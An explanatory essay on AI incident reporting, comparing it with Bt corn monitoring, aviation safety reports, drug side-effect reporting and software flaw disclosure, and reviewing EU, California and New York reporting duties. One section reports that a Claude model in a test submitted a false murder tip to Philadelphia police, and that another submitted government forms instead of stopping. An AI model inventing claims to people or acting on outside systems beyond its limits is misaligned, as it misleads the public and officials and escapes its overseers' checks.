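The EPA was right that it couldn't investigate every bad field, but a hotline would be useful even without field visits. If eight farmers in one county called the EPA about damaged Bt corn and the seed company reported no complaints there, the agency would have good reason to question the company. The inspector general made much the same point, writing that the aim was "a system of checks and balances".

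The EPA settled for less. It had just issued new rules that made companies investigate every report of unexpected rootworm damage, and it promised to publish the results each year. A company that ignored a complaint could lose its permission to sell the seed. According to *EPA Under Fire on Bt* (Unglesbee, 2016), companies also had to warn farmers, extension agents and rival seed companies within half a mile of an affected field. Growers had to start controlling the insects without waiting for laboratory confirmation, which could take up to a year.

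These rules probably fixed the worst weakness, that a company could delay action by disputing the test. But farmers still had to report to the company that sold them the seed. The new rules also replaced the random sampling, so nobody would routinely check fields without visible damage, like the one in Iowa where resistance may have been rising.

### What AI developers must report

AI laws also rely mainly on developers. Four duties matter most:

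| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems, to a national regulator | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Yes |
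| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. In May, European lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medicine. The new dates are December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, Article 73 will cover almost no systems.

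The laws also differ in what counts as an incident. In the EU, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment. The developer of a high-risk system would have to report a wrong dose that led to a patient's death, but probably not one that a nurse caught in time.

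California's law is mostly about catastrophes. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by loss of control over a model. A model that deceives its developer can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act in early 2026 to follow California's law closely, but with a shorter deadline.

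California law requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. But hardly anything a nurse or teacher sees at work would qualify. In the EU, anyone can complain to a national regulator that somebody has broken the AI Act, but a nurse who sees a bad AI summary usually doesn't know whether anyone has broken the law.

The EU's postponed rules would also require deployers to report serious incidents. A hospital that identified one would have to tell the developer immediately, and then the regulator. This is better than the arrangement for Bt corn, because the regulator could compare the hospital's account with the developer's. Reporting would still depend on the nurse telling the hospital, and on the hospital recognising the incident as serious.

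There seem to be no published figures yet on how many reports any of these laws has produced. California's first anonymized summary is due from January 2027. The state's definition is so narrow that a total of zero would not be evidence that AI systems were working well.

The American government's agreement with AI companies doesn't require them to report incidents to the government. Companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due in January. Those standards could add a duty to report incidents.

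### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, used a Philadelphia police website to offer information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

The message included "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page did not describe a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

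CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that the police learned where the tip came from on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. That was 81 days after the model sent it and two days before Anthropic published its own report. The police had marked the tip as spam and not passed it on to investigators, so it probably did little damage, but they still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person for those 81 days.

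Bypassing the developer would not have helped here. The police had the message from the start, but to them it was just another bad tip. Only Anthropic had the records connecting it to a test of an AI model. In the Iowa case, by contrast, farmers and university scientists could see the damage and test the insects without the company's help.

Anthropic probably had no legal duty to report the tip, because nobody died or was seriously harmed and the tip had nothing to do with a catastrophic risk. Even a broader law might not have shortened the delay much, because the deadlines in the EU, California and New York generally start only when the developer becomes aware of an incident or decides that one has happened. A developer that takes ten weeks to notice an incident and reports it the next day has met a 72-hour deadline. To protect the police, a law would also have to require developers to check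 what their models do on other people's websites, and set a deadline for checking.

Anthropic could have stayed silent, since the police were unlikely to trace the message. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), the company also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on another government website instead of stopping before the last step. Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

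### Objections to wider duties

Developers have good reason to worry about a duty to report every failure. In the audit of AI scribes by Fox and colleagues, 31 per cent of notes contained an error by the strict standard. If Abridge had the same error rate at UCSF, its 50,123 consultations there would have produced more than 15,000 faulty notes. A regulator would struggle to read that many reports and find the few dangerous cases among them.

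The pesticide rules deal with this by requiring individual reports of serious harm and only counts of minor harm. The EPA can also change the reporting schedule for a particular kind of incident, or ask a company for more information. An AI regulator could start with monthly counts of confirmed errors in drug doses, then ask for the individual cases if one product's count doubled. But the counts would depend on how the developer sorts its complaints. If it files a wrong dose under "customer education", the regulator may never learn of the error.

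Confidentiality is a more serious problem for reports about AI than for reports about corn. A report about an AI scribe may contain a patient's medical history, and one about a new model may reveal how it works. But a company can report to a regulator without telling the public. Pesticide companies can mark parts of a report as confidential, and California exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law.

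Too much secrecy also makes useful data harder to get. Academic researchers told the inspector general that the companies' data on Bt resistance would be useful to them. The auditors found no restriction on releasing the data, but researchers had to file freedom-of-information requests to get it. Publishing counts by product, with individual patients' details removed, would protect most of the information that needs to stay confidential.

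Some reports could also help criminals, since a full account of how someone got a model to explain a dangerous procedure is close to a set of instructions. Child-safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted also worried that people reporting illegal images might spread them by accident. Keeping such reports out of public databases isn't enough, because a regulator can be hacked. The developer could send a short description immediately and show the working details only to a few officials on a secure system. The objection has very little force for reports of wrong drug doses or false diagnoses.

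Wider duties might also discourage developers from looking for failures. Anthropic made headlines because it searched its own records and published what it found, whereas a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. The EPA's 2016 rules for Bt corn partly avoid this problem, because a company can lose its permission to sell if it fails to investigate a complaint. An AI law could likewise penalise developers who fail to search their logs, and be more lenient with those who promptly and honestly report what they find.

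## Where does the comparison with farming break down?

Seed companies can't see what happens in their customers' fields, but AI developers usually have logs of what people asked their models and how the models answered. Logs make it much easier to work out how common a failure is because they show the total use, which Kevin Bradley never had for dicamba. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 reporting systems from public health, transport and digital security and names this missing total as an unsolved problem, although AI developers know it for their own products.

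But a log usually ends when the user closes the conversation. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes a patient-safety researcher, Ratwani, whose organisation found several errors per patient visit in AI-drafted notes, including omissions of critical information. A developer could find many of these by comparing the recording with the draft, but wouldn't know whether the doctor corrected the note or what the patient took as a result. It would be like a seed company that knew what every farmer had planted but nothing about the harvest. Logs are therefore better than farmers' reports for counting failures, but developers still need users to tell them what the failures led to.

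### Weeks instead of seasons

A corn breeder usually gets one harvest a year from a farmer's field, while a developer may replace a model within weeks. The model may be gone by the time anyone reads a report about it, and most of the forms that Longpre and colleagues compared have no proper field for the model's version. Tests done before release also go out of date, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns that rapid changes in capability make them "a moving target".

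However, speed also makes repairs easier to test. Gassmann's team had to keep rootworm eggs cold for at least five months before they could test the insects, whereas a developer can rerun a failed request the same afternoon. But one good answer is weak evidence that a repair worked, because a model's answers vary. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point out that companies can patch a security flaw, but AI failures are probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself.

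On balance, AI reports should be more useful than farmers' reports because developers can test repairs faster, as long as someone records the model version and the user's exact input. Suppose an AI scribe halves a certain dose in 2 per cent of its notes. If the developer changes the model and then gets 150 correct notes in a row, the change has probably helped, because the old version would produce such a run only about 5 per cent of the time. A plant breeder would need 150 plots and a whole summer for a similar test. The developer can also rerun the case on every later model, so a report can stay useful long after the model it describes has gone.

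### Private products

Public extension services mostly passed on the results of public research. An experiment station had no sales to lose when a farmer criticised a new variety, but an AI developer can lose sales when users report failures. This is a good reason to expect developers to behave more like the companies that sold dicamba and Bt corn than like the potato researchers in Peru. Those companies helped some of the farmers who complained but disputed evidence that threatened their products.

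Companies outside farming have done the same. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers under investigation by the American road-safety regulator denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem the regulator had identified. Some American states used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies failed to report thefts that included the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

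Private products also reach people through sellers, who hear about most of the problems. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and a government agency only 10 per cent. If AI users behave similarly, most complaints will go to whoever supplied the tool, not to the model's developer. The comparison with farming works here only if the developer corresponds to the seed company rather than the experiment station.

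### A billion users in every trade

Longpre and colleagues say that billions of people use general-purpose AI. At the recommended ratio of one agent to 500 farmers, even one billion users would need two million agents, about twice the number of extension workers in the world in 2004. One agent also could not know enough about law, teaching, medicine and accounting to judge what AI gets wrong in all of them.

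Field agents can't visit every AI user, but extension services never visited every farmer either. About a thousand sentinel plots were enough to monitor soybean rust across the United States. Agents could visit a sample of workplaces, though this would miss people who use a chatbot alone at home.

AI could do some of the agents' work, and the evidence is best for sorting reports. *PSEBench* (2026) tested 15 language models on 5,074 artificial patient-safety cases. The models had to apply Minnesota's list of 29 kinds of event that hospitals must report. The test found gaps to close before hospitals could rely on such sorting, though models have improved since the study came out in June. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) covers another task, matching new reports to incidents already in the AI Incident Database. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis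 of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes software that turns reports from pilots and other aviation staff into accident scenarios for safety engineers.

There is much less evidence on interviewing. A current model can ask a nurse which drug was wrong and what she did next, but no published trial seems to compare an AI interviewer with a human one for reports of this kind. A nurse who fears blame may not confide in software that her employer or the developer provides. If the interviewer runs on the same model as the faulty product, it may also miss the error. For now, it makes sense to let AI sort reports and ask the first questions, and to have people follow up the serious or puzzling cases.

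### Reports that could do harm

A farmer who tells the neighbours about wrapped tassels puts nobody in danger, but some AI reports expose patients' records or show how to bypass a model's safeguards. Some bypass methods work on several companies' models, and Longpre and colleagues note that people already post many of them on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

Wei and Heim distinguish between safety problems, where sharing information is essential for learning, and security problems, where sharing it can help attackers. A wrong dose in an AI note is a safety problem, and the hospital can share a report of it widely after removing the patient's details. Extension services have almost no experience with security problems, so farming is a poor guide to handling them. Software companies and aviation authorities have much more experience keeping reports confidential.

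### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Proposals for AI reporting usually borrow from industries other than farming. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists precedents in transport, public health and cybersecurity, and Dai and colleagues say vaccine and aviation reporting inspired their scheme.

The American aviation reporting system began after a crash that an earlier report might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains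 that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then asked NASA to collect reports because NASA had no part in enforcing the rules. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and has received more than 2.3 million reports.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and one of them may phone the reporter to clarify something. They combine reports about the same event, remove anything that identifies the reporter, and destroy the originals. If they find a hazard, they alert whoever can deal with it. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not make out in bad weather.

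The main advantage of aviation reporting over extension is that pilots don't have to decide whether a problem was their own fault before reporting it. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the breach was accidental, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had no other violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A pilot who may have made a mistake therefore has a good reason to report it. Adam Hart, the nurse who questioned a sepsis alert in Nevada, had no such protection. His hospital could have offered some, and this might well have encouraged reporting, since 72 per cent of physicians in a survey cited by Wei and Heim said they would report more if courts couldn't obtain the reports. But most AI users don't need a licence, so no regulator has a penalty to waive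 for them.

Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the gold standard of voluntary reporting but doubt that it would suit AI. When the Federal Railroad Administration had NASA set up a similar system for railways, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete hard and dislike sharing technical details. Unions help to run one of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost none. ASRS also serves a single industry, and more than half of the reports it received in February 2026 came from airline and air-taxi pilots.

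NASA doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and it can't order anyone to fix a problem. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The Washington Examiner (2026) reports that several systems had recorded more than 15,200 incidents since 2021 in which helicopters and commercial planes flew too close to each other near the airport. The FAA mostly reviewed these one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. An investigator said that "the pattern was missed", that staff feared retaliation, and that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad.

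After a near miss in 2013, a local group also recommended moving the helicopter route, but the FAA didn't do it. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, criticises the FAA for failing to act on this kind of advice. Researchers in Kenya could ignore extension workers in much the same way. But the NTSB is separate from the FAA and could say publicly what had gone wrong. AI has no equivalent board, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases lack the investigators that aviation has. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without separate investigators, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

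### Side effects and unclear causes

Drug reactions are more like AI failures, because the cause is often uncertain. A patient with a rash may be reacting to a drug, another drug, or the illness itself. In the United States, manufacturers must report suspected reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and doctors and patients can choose to. Analysts can look for patterns in these reports, as they do with vaccines. The FDA announced in March 2026 that it was merging its separate databases and publishing reports in real time, which should make patterns easier to find.

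Independent researchers have improved on this by investigating individual cases. RADAR, a project that academics and regulators set up in 1998, found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine reports had missed. Gailmard and colleagues say that it found such reactions sooner than the FDA did alone and that its work led to changes in drug labels. RADAR's researchers did much the same job for patients across the country as Gayle Worf, the plant pathologist, did when he followed up on one Wisconsin grower's diseased corn.

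Most reactions never get that far because nobody reports them. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that found under-reporting as high as 94 per cent. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 per cent of the country's 674 episodes over six years, or about 27. Inviting the public to report brings in more cases, but not necessarily the serious ones. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that growth in the European Union's database has come mainly from non-serious reports by people who aren't health professionals.

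Reporting can be far more complete when the cause is obvious. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Airlines differ from hospitals in many ways, but a dead goose in an engine makes it clear what happened. It is much harder to tell what happened when an AI summary contains a false diagnosis, so reporting rates for AI failures will probably be closer to those for drug reactions.

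### Software flaws

Software security is best at getting reports of flaws to people who can repair them. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, a defence research agency and Carnegie Mellon University set up the CERT Coordination Center. The center helps to arrange coordinated disclosure, which gives companies time to prepare a repair before attackers hear about the flaw. A shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures gives each flaw a standard name, so companies can tell when they are discussing the same one. Gailmard and colleagues also describe a pilot scheme in which the American cybersecurity agency warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, leading them to deal with over three million vulnerabilities.

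This process depends on someone demonstrating the flaw. A security researcher can usually do that, but a teacher who suspects that a marking tool is harsh on some pupils probably can't. The process also works best when a company can issue a patch, which is often impossible for an AI failure that happens only some of the time. Good disclosure between companies hasn't produced simple rules for reporting to government either. According to Wei and Heim, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cyber incidents.

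The table below compares the three systems with a good extension service, whose agents actually visit farms. The ratings are rough judgements, because nobody has measured all four systems in the same way.

| Step | Aviation (ASRS) | Drug side effects | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | Similar | Similar | Better: experts look for flaws |
| Deciding whose mistake it was | Better: pilots can report their own | No better | Better, if the finder can demonstrate the flaw |
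| Reporting it | Better: protection from penalties | Better for manufacturers, poor for doctors | Better for experts |
| Diagnosing it | Worse: NASA doesn't verify reports | Better when researchers investigate | Better |
| Pooling cases | Better | Better | Better |
| Reaching someone with authority | Better, but they may not act | Better | Better |
| Hearing back | Worse: mainly a receipt and a newsletter | Little evidence | Better for the finder |

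### What an agent could have done in Nevada

Extension works better in cases like Hart's, where it was unclear whether the fault lay in the software's alert or in the hospital's rule about fluids. Under a system like ASRS, an analyst could have phoned him and alerted the hospital, but would not have checked whether the patient had sepsis. A database modeled on drug reporting might never have received the case, because the patient came to no harm. A software company would have wanted Hart to demonstrate the problem, which he couldn't do without another patient like her.

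A visiting agent could have read the hospital's protocol, asked other nurses about the alert, and compared the ward with one that used the same software but left the fluid dose to the doctor. Each such investigation takes hours, so it makes sense only for problems that are serious or that several people have noticed.

Agents can also help people who have no reporting system of their own. Gailmard and colleagues recommend sending AI failures to existing systems where possible, so that a faulty medical device goes to the FDA and an aviation problem to ASRS. That would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but a school or a small council has no equivalent. Wei and Heim use farm pesticides as an example of reporting that covers many kinds of people.

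Finally, an agent can go back to find out whether a change helped. ASRS analysts can't later ask a pilot this, because ASRS protects pilots by destroying the record of who they are. Wei and Heim note that anonymous reports can make follow-up impossible. An agent who knows the ward can return a month after the hospital changes its rule and find out whether the alert still causes the nurses trouble.
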